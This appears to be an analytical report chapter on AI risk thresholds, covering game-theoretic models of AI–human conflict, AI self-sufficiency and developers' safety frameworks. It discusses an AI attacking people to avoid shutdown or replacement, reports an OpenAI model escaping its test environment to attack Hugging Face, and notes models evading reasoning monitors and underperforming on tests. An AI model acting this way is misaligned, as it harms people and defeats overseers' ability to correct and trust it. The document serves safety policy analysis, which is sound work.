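Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. If it shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the owner has good reason to switch the current one off. An AI that expects this has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with the following payoffs, in which an "attack" by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

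| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 from peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be shut down would be unreliable, because it benefits AIs at people's expense and people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable. A treaty against attacking wouldn't work either, because no court could punish the winner of a war. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, an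 AI would gain more from 1,667 trades than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack.

That calculation leaves out the chance that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would only require more trades, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of trades will be enough. If trade has a chance *h* of ending after each exchange, its expected value is 3/*h*, which is above 5,000 only if *h* is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, that is about a 20% chance per year that trade will end. An AI that expected its owner to replace it within months would therefore still gain by attacking, unless its legal rights also protected it from replacement or it traded much more often.

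Trade also has to remain useful to the AI. Salib and Goldstein argue that it could, even if AIs became better than people at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might need half an hour to do her own taxes, at a cost of $500 in lost work, so she gains by paying a slower accountant $300 to do them. But the argument fails if people use up something the AI needs more than their labour, such as energy.

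Even when trade is valuable, each side will attack if it is sure enough that the other is about to. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant these rights early, as evidence that people intend to cooperate. They accept that rights could help an AI gather wealth and become powerful enough to win a later war. To prevent this, they would make an AI's rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight.

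Salib and Goldstein's starting point seems too pessimistic for an AI with a small lead. They give the AI a payoff of 5,000 for attacking people who leave it alone, which assumes that the attack is likely to succeed. Their example of how war destroys resources is more reassuring. If war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, war would be worth 40% of the total to each. By the same reasoning, war would be worth 8% to an AI with a 10% chance of winning, so the AI would do better under any peaceful arrangement that gave it more than 8%.

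A rapid change in power could ruin that bargain. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise from 10% to 90% next year. It would then value war at 72% and could demand at least that much, leaving people with 28% or less. People who foresaw this could expect 72% from fighting now, so they would have reason to attack first. The AI might promise not to use its new power, but nobody could enforce the promise. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a separate paper by Goldstein, argues that such problems are especially likely between people and AI, and that the two sides may disagree about who would win because AI abilities are hard to measure. So Salib and Goldstein's proposal is most promising if the AI's lead stays modest.

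### Would the first dangerous AI be only just dangerous?

Some people expect the first AI that can cause a catastrophe to be barely able to do so, by analogy with human evolution. Evolution works in small steps, and the first species intelligent enough to build a technological civilisation started building one, so humans may be close to the least intelligent creatures that could. Similarly, if more capable AI is harder to make, developers will reach the minimum level for catastrophe before they reach anything far above it. That minimum also falls as people let machines control more. In 2010, trading programs with no general intelligence helped cause a brief stock-market crash of about a trillion dollars.

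If this is right, AIs with a modest lead may matter most. One reply is that the feedback loop in AI research would start before AI could destroy humanity, since making an AI slightly better takes only a good AI researcher. The first system capable of causing a catastrophe would then soon far exceed the minimum capability needed. The tests of whole research projects described earlier suggest that AI can't yet run the loop alone. Self-improvement might also carry an AI past the level needed for catastrophe and then stall.

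Another reply is that developers move in large jumps, because training a model only slightly bigger than the last one wastes money. But recent jumps in general capability have been fairly small. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, gained five points on Epoch's index. If the minimum capability needed for catastrophe fell at random within a jump of that size, the new model would be 2.5 points above it on average, or about two months of progress at the usual pace. Jumps in a single dangerous skill can be larger, as with Claude Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws.

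The number of copies could also jump. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* describes a "hardware overhang", in which the world has plenty of computers before anyone knows how to run general intelligence on them. When someone finds out how, thousands or millions of copies could start work almost at once. The first dangerous AI might then be only just clever enough but have far more copies than it needed.

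The first AI able to cause a catastrophe may not be the first to try. A system with a 99% chance of success might wait another week to improve its odds, while a weaker one that expected its developer to replace it might attack with only a 10% chance.

### How long AI will need people

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because people run the power stations and make the chips. In January 2026, Cotra proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone. It means a population of AI systems, together with the robots, factories and power supply they need, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would need both the intelligence and the machines to repair power plants, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make those wafers into chips.

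Until AI is self-sufficient, killing everyone would defeat any aim that requires the AI to survive. This should restrain an AI that understands its situation and plans ahead, but it would not restrain one that has no long-term aims or underestimates how much it needs people.

An AI's dependence on human workers also does little to prevent other disasters. An AI could control the world while people continued to do the physical work, under threat or for pay. It could kill ten million people, a little over 0.1% of humanity, and still have plenty of workers. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions.

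In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, debate when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it could happen within five years and probably will within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee's main reason is that machines spread slowly in the physical world. Six years after he saw delivery robots working well on a university campus, they were still far from common. Robots need repairs, and their hands are much less sensitive than human ones. Much of the knowledge that keeps a chip factory running exists only in its workers' heads. He expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs while people do the rest.

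Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies, and that companies will train AI on factory work because the world badly needs more chips. AI might also not need humanoid robots if it invents tiny machines that copy themselves, as bacteria do.

The timing depends heavily on how many robots AI needs. Suppose that factories build 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. Even if none wore out, it would take eight years to build a total of five million and thirteen years to build a hundred million. Cotra's ten-year forecast is therefore plausible if a few million capable robots are enough. If AI needs a hundred million within ten years, production has to more than double each year or AI has to find another way.

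Partial independence could come much sooner. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, at least a decade before robots could replace them. He expects this to take tens of millions of people, and he hopes they would refuse. Cotra guesses that today's AI also depends on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI could find enough workers by threatening some people and recruiting others who were willing.

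## Choosing a threshold for precautions

Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI, which leaves open what people should wait for instead. A useful threshold of concern has to come before an AI can do great harm, and people have to be able to tell when an AI has reached it. Many proposed thresholds meet only one of these requirements.

### AGI and superintelligence

The best-known label is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When the company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a more cautious claim, that Astra meaningfully approximates AGI.

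OpenAI's definition doesn't specify which humans an AI has to outperform, or whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or pay. The example system outperforms humans only at remote work. Dingel and Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home, and that those jobs accounted for 46% of all wages. Both shares are less than half, so a strict reader could deny that the system is AGI even though it beats every expert at AI research and computer hacking. Someone who read the definition more loosely could say that AGI has already arrived, although none of the six models Hong tried on Epoch AI's work met the standard for Epoch AI's staff.

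AGI could therefore arrive before, during or after the period when AI systems are only slightly smarter than humans, depending on how it is defined. Superintelligence means being vastly better than people, so by definition it comes after that period. A company that waited for superintelligence before taking special precautions would take none during the period whose danger is in dispute.

### Planning and strategy

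Carlsmith looked for the properties that would make an AI dangerous, whatever its general ability. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns systems that meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some task that brings significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Planning:** it makes and carries out plans, using a model of the world.
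- **Strategic awareness:** that model is accurate enough to represent what the system would gain from having power over people.

An AI meets the first condition if it is better than humans at one powerful task, so an AI with uneven abilities can meet it long before it is modestly better than humans at everything. AI systems in late 2026 arguably meet it through their results in mathematics. They also carry out long plans and can explain why money and computer access are useful, though it is less clear how much that knowledge guides what they do.

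If current systems already meet all three conditions, or nearly do, the conditions are too broad to work as an alarm. Carlsmith designed them to identify systems that could seek power, not to serve as an alarm, and the rest of Carlsmith's argument is about whether such systems would seek power and whether they would succeed. A developer could still use the conditions to rule systems out, since a system that clearly fails one of them, such as a program that only predicts protein shapes, is unlikely to try to take over.

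The essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* sets a much higher threshold. It proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. The relevant skills are those of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen: predicting people, building coalitions, and acquiring resources over years while adjusting the plan. General ability isn't necessary, because an AI that can't solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, for example, can pay someone to do it.

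One copy of the example system would fall well short of this bar, because it is only slightly better than the best individual. A million fast copies might reach it if they had money and access to important systems. The definition covers what an agent can do in its actual circumstances, so the same program could be harmless on a laptop but strategically superhuman with ten billion dollars. A developer who tests only the model can't tell whether it would reach the bar in those circumstances. A small lead in long-range strategy could also take decades to observe, by the earlier calculation.

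A reader of the essay objected that the threshold moves. As people gain AI advisers, the best human groups get better at strategy, so AI might never cross the threshold, however powerful it became. The author replied that human strategic ability has always changed, for example with the invention of crowdfunding, and agreed that people could in principle stay ahead. But AI systems could adopt most of the same improvements, except changes to human brains themselves.

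A threshold that rises with human capability makes sense for judging who would win a conflict, because the outcome depends only on relative strength. It is much less suitable for deciding when to take precautions. If people and AI both became ten times as capable, AI would be no closer to the threshold, but an AI that attacked and lost could do far more damage before it was defeated. An AI could also gain what Sotala calls a "major strategic advantage", which requires only the ability to cause a global catastrophe, well before it was better at strategy than the best human groups.

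### Taking the people away

In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring how much a field still needs people by imagining that all the humans were removed from it and asking what would happen to its output. In every major part of the economy, output would currently fall by 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farms far more productive, but they would stand idle if nobody could work.

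| Milestone | What it means | When Cotra expects it in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, output falls by less than 100% | Within a couple of years, and possibly already |
| Parity | Losing the people slows progress less than losing the AI would | About two years after adequacy |
| Supremacy | Progress speeds up when the people leave | Within another year |

Suppose a company's research would slow by 60% without its people and by 80% without its AI. The company has passed parity, even though people still do important work there. The two figures add up to more than 100% because people and AI make each other more productive.

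AI systems would probably reach adequacy in AI research before they reached a modest lead. A huge number of AI agents, each worse than a good researcher, might still make slow progress without human help. The example system would be past parity, and it might have reached supremacy if waiting for people to read and approve its work slowed the research more than their ideas sped it up.

Cotra points out that adequacy is hard to notice because no company would hand its research over to AI systems that could only just keep it going. Cotra thinks today's agents would probably get stuck within weeks, but isn't certain. Companies could find out more by leaving agents alone with a small project for a month. The tests of whole research projects described earlier were roughly this kind of experiment.

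Cotra applies the same milestones to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. The adequacy milestone for production is close to self-sufficient AI. At the supremacy milestone, people would be worse than useless at any physical task with a measurable outcome, every country would rely on an automated military, and taking over the world would be "trivial" for AI systems that wanted to. The production milestones are worth tracking, but the later ones would come far too late to trigger precautions.

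### The thresholds that companies use

The leading developers set their own thresholds in voluntary safety frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The table paraphrases the main thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026).

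| | AI research | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or it doubles the pace of AI progress | No separate threshold | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make weapons. Upper: replaces one of the few hundred specialists needed for new ones |
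| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving each researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Helps novices make known weapons |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or five times the 2024 pace of progress for several months | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process itself |
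| Google DeepMind, critical levels | Could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks | Could help cause severe harm through cyberattacks | Could help cause severe harm with such weapons |

Most of these thresholds apply to one field, so an AI can cross one while still behind people in other fields. Helping a novice make a known weapon takes about the ability of a good tutor, who knows much less than the best expert. Replacing a world-leading weapons specialist would take roughly a modest lead over people, but only in that field. Anthropic's research threshold is also close to a modest lead, since it requires AI to match a whole staff of skilled people.

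The research thresholds would give warning at very different times. Anthropic acts when the pace of progress doubles. One of OpenAI's two Critical tests is met only after progress has run at five times the 2024 pace for several months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the usual pace is 14 points a year, three months at five times that pace would add 17.5 points. OpenAI would therefore have gained more than a year's normal progress before this test confirmed the speedup. Its other test, a superhuman research scientist, should be met sooner. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company never explains how such a system would differ from current AI that is superhuman at narrow tasks.

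Anthropic also has a threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with those of the people using it. An AI reaches this threshold when people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive systems, and when it could plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. It needs only "moderate" ability to act alone and deceive people. This is the only company threshold discussed here that depends on an AI's access and how much people rely on it, as well as its skill, and an AI no smarter than humans could cross it.

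### What happens when an AI crosses one

OpenAI won't deploy a High model until it has reduced the risks enough, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development too. Google DeepMind requires protection against misuse only before it releases a model outside the company. If a model reaches a critical level in AI research, high-risk use inside the company needs protection as well, but development can continue. Google DeepMind also counts its own release as adding little risk if rival models are just as capable and poorly protected.

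Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was stricter. The company committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises some measures whatever other developers do, including filters against weapons requests, better security, detailed monitoring of its AI development and outside review. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry. Its promise to delay development until it can meet them covers only limited cases, such as when it has a clear lead over all its competitors.

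OpenAI has publicly declared the most threshold crossings. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* rated the company's summer 2026 models High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. On September 1, *Path to Astra* announced OpenAI's first Critical rating, for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement (Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Anthropic has applied its stronger protections against weapons misuse since May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. Google said in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the critical level itself.

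The first Critical rating is the best evidence of what a threshold does in practice. In July 2026, before that rating, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI was then treating its newest models as High. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reports a dispute over whether the attack already met the Critical definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if it didn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought Critical might require a more serious break-in, such as taking control of an operating system's core. OpenAI's definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" systems, so a single successful attack doesn't settle whether the model met it.

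On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a different model from the one that attacked Hugging Face. Without waiting for proof, the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the burden of precautions, though some of it was due to the Hugging Face attack. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. At that rate, computers that could run a million copies of the example system without monitoring could run about 833,000 with it.

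OpenAI released Astra four weeks after the first warning. The threshold had caused delay and expense, but it had not kept the model from the public. These frameworks do not necessarily require a company to stop when a model crosses a "critical" line.

### Stopping short of superintelligence

Two proposals from late 2025 would have governments stop development instead. In October, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

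Most, and perhaps all, AI systems with only a modest lead over humans would fall below that line. Current AI would be legal, and so would an AI that was far ahead of people in nine tenths of fields and behind them in the rest. A ban on superintelligence would also be hard to enforce if the feedback loop in AI research were fast. In the earlier example, 10,000 copies of the system made a year's usual progress in about three months, so inspectors who checked a company once a year could miss the whole transition.

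The other proposal sets its line far lower. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring above 10²². It would also require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the ban:

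10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 used about 1,300 times as much computing as the draft allows. GPT-4 used 30 times as much, according to the earlier figures. The draft's limit would therefore stop new models well before they gained a modest lead over humans, but it would also prevent most of the benefits that larger models could bring.

Computing is easier to check than ability. Inspectors can count chips, and they can apply the limit before training starts, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. But the same amount of computing produces better AI every year. If training efficiency kept tripling annually, then in about six and a half years 10²⁴ operations would be enough to train a model as capable as the largest 2026 models. The draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient methods, which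 is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on the grounds that stopping alone would only let less careful developers take the lead. If that is right, a threshold that requires stopping has to bind all developers, which is an argument for a treaty. But the same competition means such a threshold may never come into force, because a treaty needs the agreement of countries that each hope to win.

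### How far below the danger to draw the line

Testing a model, agreeing on what the results mean and putting safeguards in place all take time, and AI keeps improving while people do this. The threshold therefore has to be lower than the level at which the danger begins. If capability rises 14 index points a year and the response takes four months, the gap has to be at least:

14 × 4/12 = 4.7 points

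So the line should be about five points below the danger level. That assumes capability rises smoothly, but it actually rises in steps, when a company finishes a new model. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record by five points in a single release. A model just below the line could have a successor that was already at the danger level when its developers first tested it. To allow for this, we can add the largest likely jump:

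margin = pace of progress × time to respond + largest likely jump

| Pace, in points a year | Time to respond | Largest jump | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 months | None | 4.7 points |
| 14 | 4 months | 5 points | 9.7 points |
| 28 | 4 months | 5 points | 14.3 points |
| 14 | 1 month | 5 points | 6.2 points |

The third row uses double the usual pace, in line with METR's finding about Anthropic. A margin of 14 points is a year of progress at the usual pace, so a developer would have to start strict precautions with models that seemed far from dangerous.

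A developer can use a smaller margin if it pauses development during tests, as OpenAI partly did in August, because its own models then stop improving. Pausing doesn't help against rivals who continue development.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a fixed sixfold buffer in effective computing, which counts better software as extra computing. If effective computing grew ninefold a year, a figure Anthropic uses as an illustration, the buffer would last about ten months, or about six at the faster growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. Anthropic dropped the number in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

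Google DeepMind's version is more flexible. It sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may lower these thresholds or test more often. It may also change a threshold if a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the critical level. That is sensible when the first threshold was too cautious, but it also lets a company under commercial pressure raise its own thresholds.

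All of this depends on knowing where the danger level is. No one has put it at a particular number on the index, and it differs between skills. A system's general score could stay well below the danger level even after one of its skills had become dangerous, as Claude Mythos Preview's jump in exploiting software flaws suggests.

### When the tests are unreliable

Some tests are too imprecise to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a model solves half the problems in a set of 50, the margin of error from chance alone is about 14 percentage points either way. Anthropic's test for AI research is similarly imprecise. Its threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, and METR's estimated range for the company runs from well below that to well above it. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

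Anthropic's July revision shows one reason for the difficulty. One of its two tests for automated research is whether the pace of progress has doubled. If other sources of progress slowed and AI made up the difference, the overall pace would stay the same and would not count as a doubling. Anthropic defines it this way because it wants to detect the start of a runaway loop, and a steady pace isn't one. But AI could then be doing most of the company's research without meeting this test. The other test, whether AI could replace the whole research staff, might still be met.

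Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model may do much better with more computing time, better tools or a better-written request, and criminals or rival governments may try harder than the developer did. A low score therefore shows only that the testers didn't get the model to do the task.

A model that can recognize a test may also behave differently during it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading as models improve. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks, so developers take the possibility seriously. The problem is worst for late thresholds,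 because more capable systems are better at hiding what they can do.

Finally, the companies mostly judge themselves. The critic of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold found that outsiders had tested GPT-5.5's skills in biology and cybersecurity, but that self-improvement was the only category in the system card with no outside evaluators. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* likewise criticises that company's reliance on internal judgement. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that outsiders can do better, despite the redactions.

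### Too early or too late

A line that is too low holds back useful work and may also teach people to ignore it. Suppose that one new model in 20 is dangerous, and that a test raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Only about a third of its alarms will be real:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%

If the threshold is too low, managers who lose weeks of work to each false alarm will soon want to raise it or question the test. People will take an alarm from a threshold that is too high seriously, but they may have no time left to build the required safeguards.

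How to balance these errors depends on how likely and how bad a disaster would be. Suppose strict precautions lose one unit of benefit per month, so starting a year too early loses 12 units, while starting too late brings a 2% chance of a disaster that would lose 1,000 units, an expected loss of 20. The earlier threshold is then better. If the chance is only 1%, the expected loss is 10 and the later threshold is slightly better, so people who disagree only about that one percentage point can choose different thresholds.

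People who think that a modest lead is manageable would reserve the strictest measures for an AI that could beat the best human groups even when those groups had their own AI tools. Until then, they would rely on ordinary testing and stronger public defences. Narayanan and Kapoor would also closely measure the feedback loop in AI research, since a sudden acceleration could prove them wrong. People who share Karnofsky's worry about the number of AI copies would want strict security before anyone could run millions of them at human level. They would consider adequacy in AI research a better trigger than supremacy, and some would prefer a limit on computing power because it doesn't depend on recognising adequacy in time.

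The two sides disagree less about specific weapons. Even Narayanan could accept some form of pause if there were compelling evidence that AI could help untrained people make a deadly virus. A threshold for that ability doesn't require deciding whether AI is smarter than humans.

They could also agree on early thresholds that trigger light measures, such as extra testing and monitoring, and later thresholds that trigger more demanding ones. A false alarm at the first threshold would waste little effort, and people would have working safeguards before reaching the second. Google DeepMind partly did this in April, when it added "tracked" levels below some of its critical ones, including one for AI that can act stealthily and understands its own situation. Anthropic has suggested adding earlier, more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding requirements.
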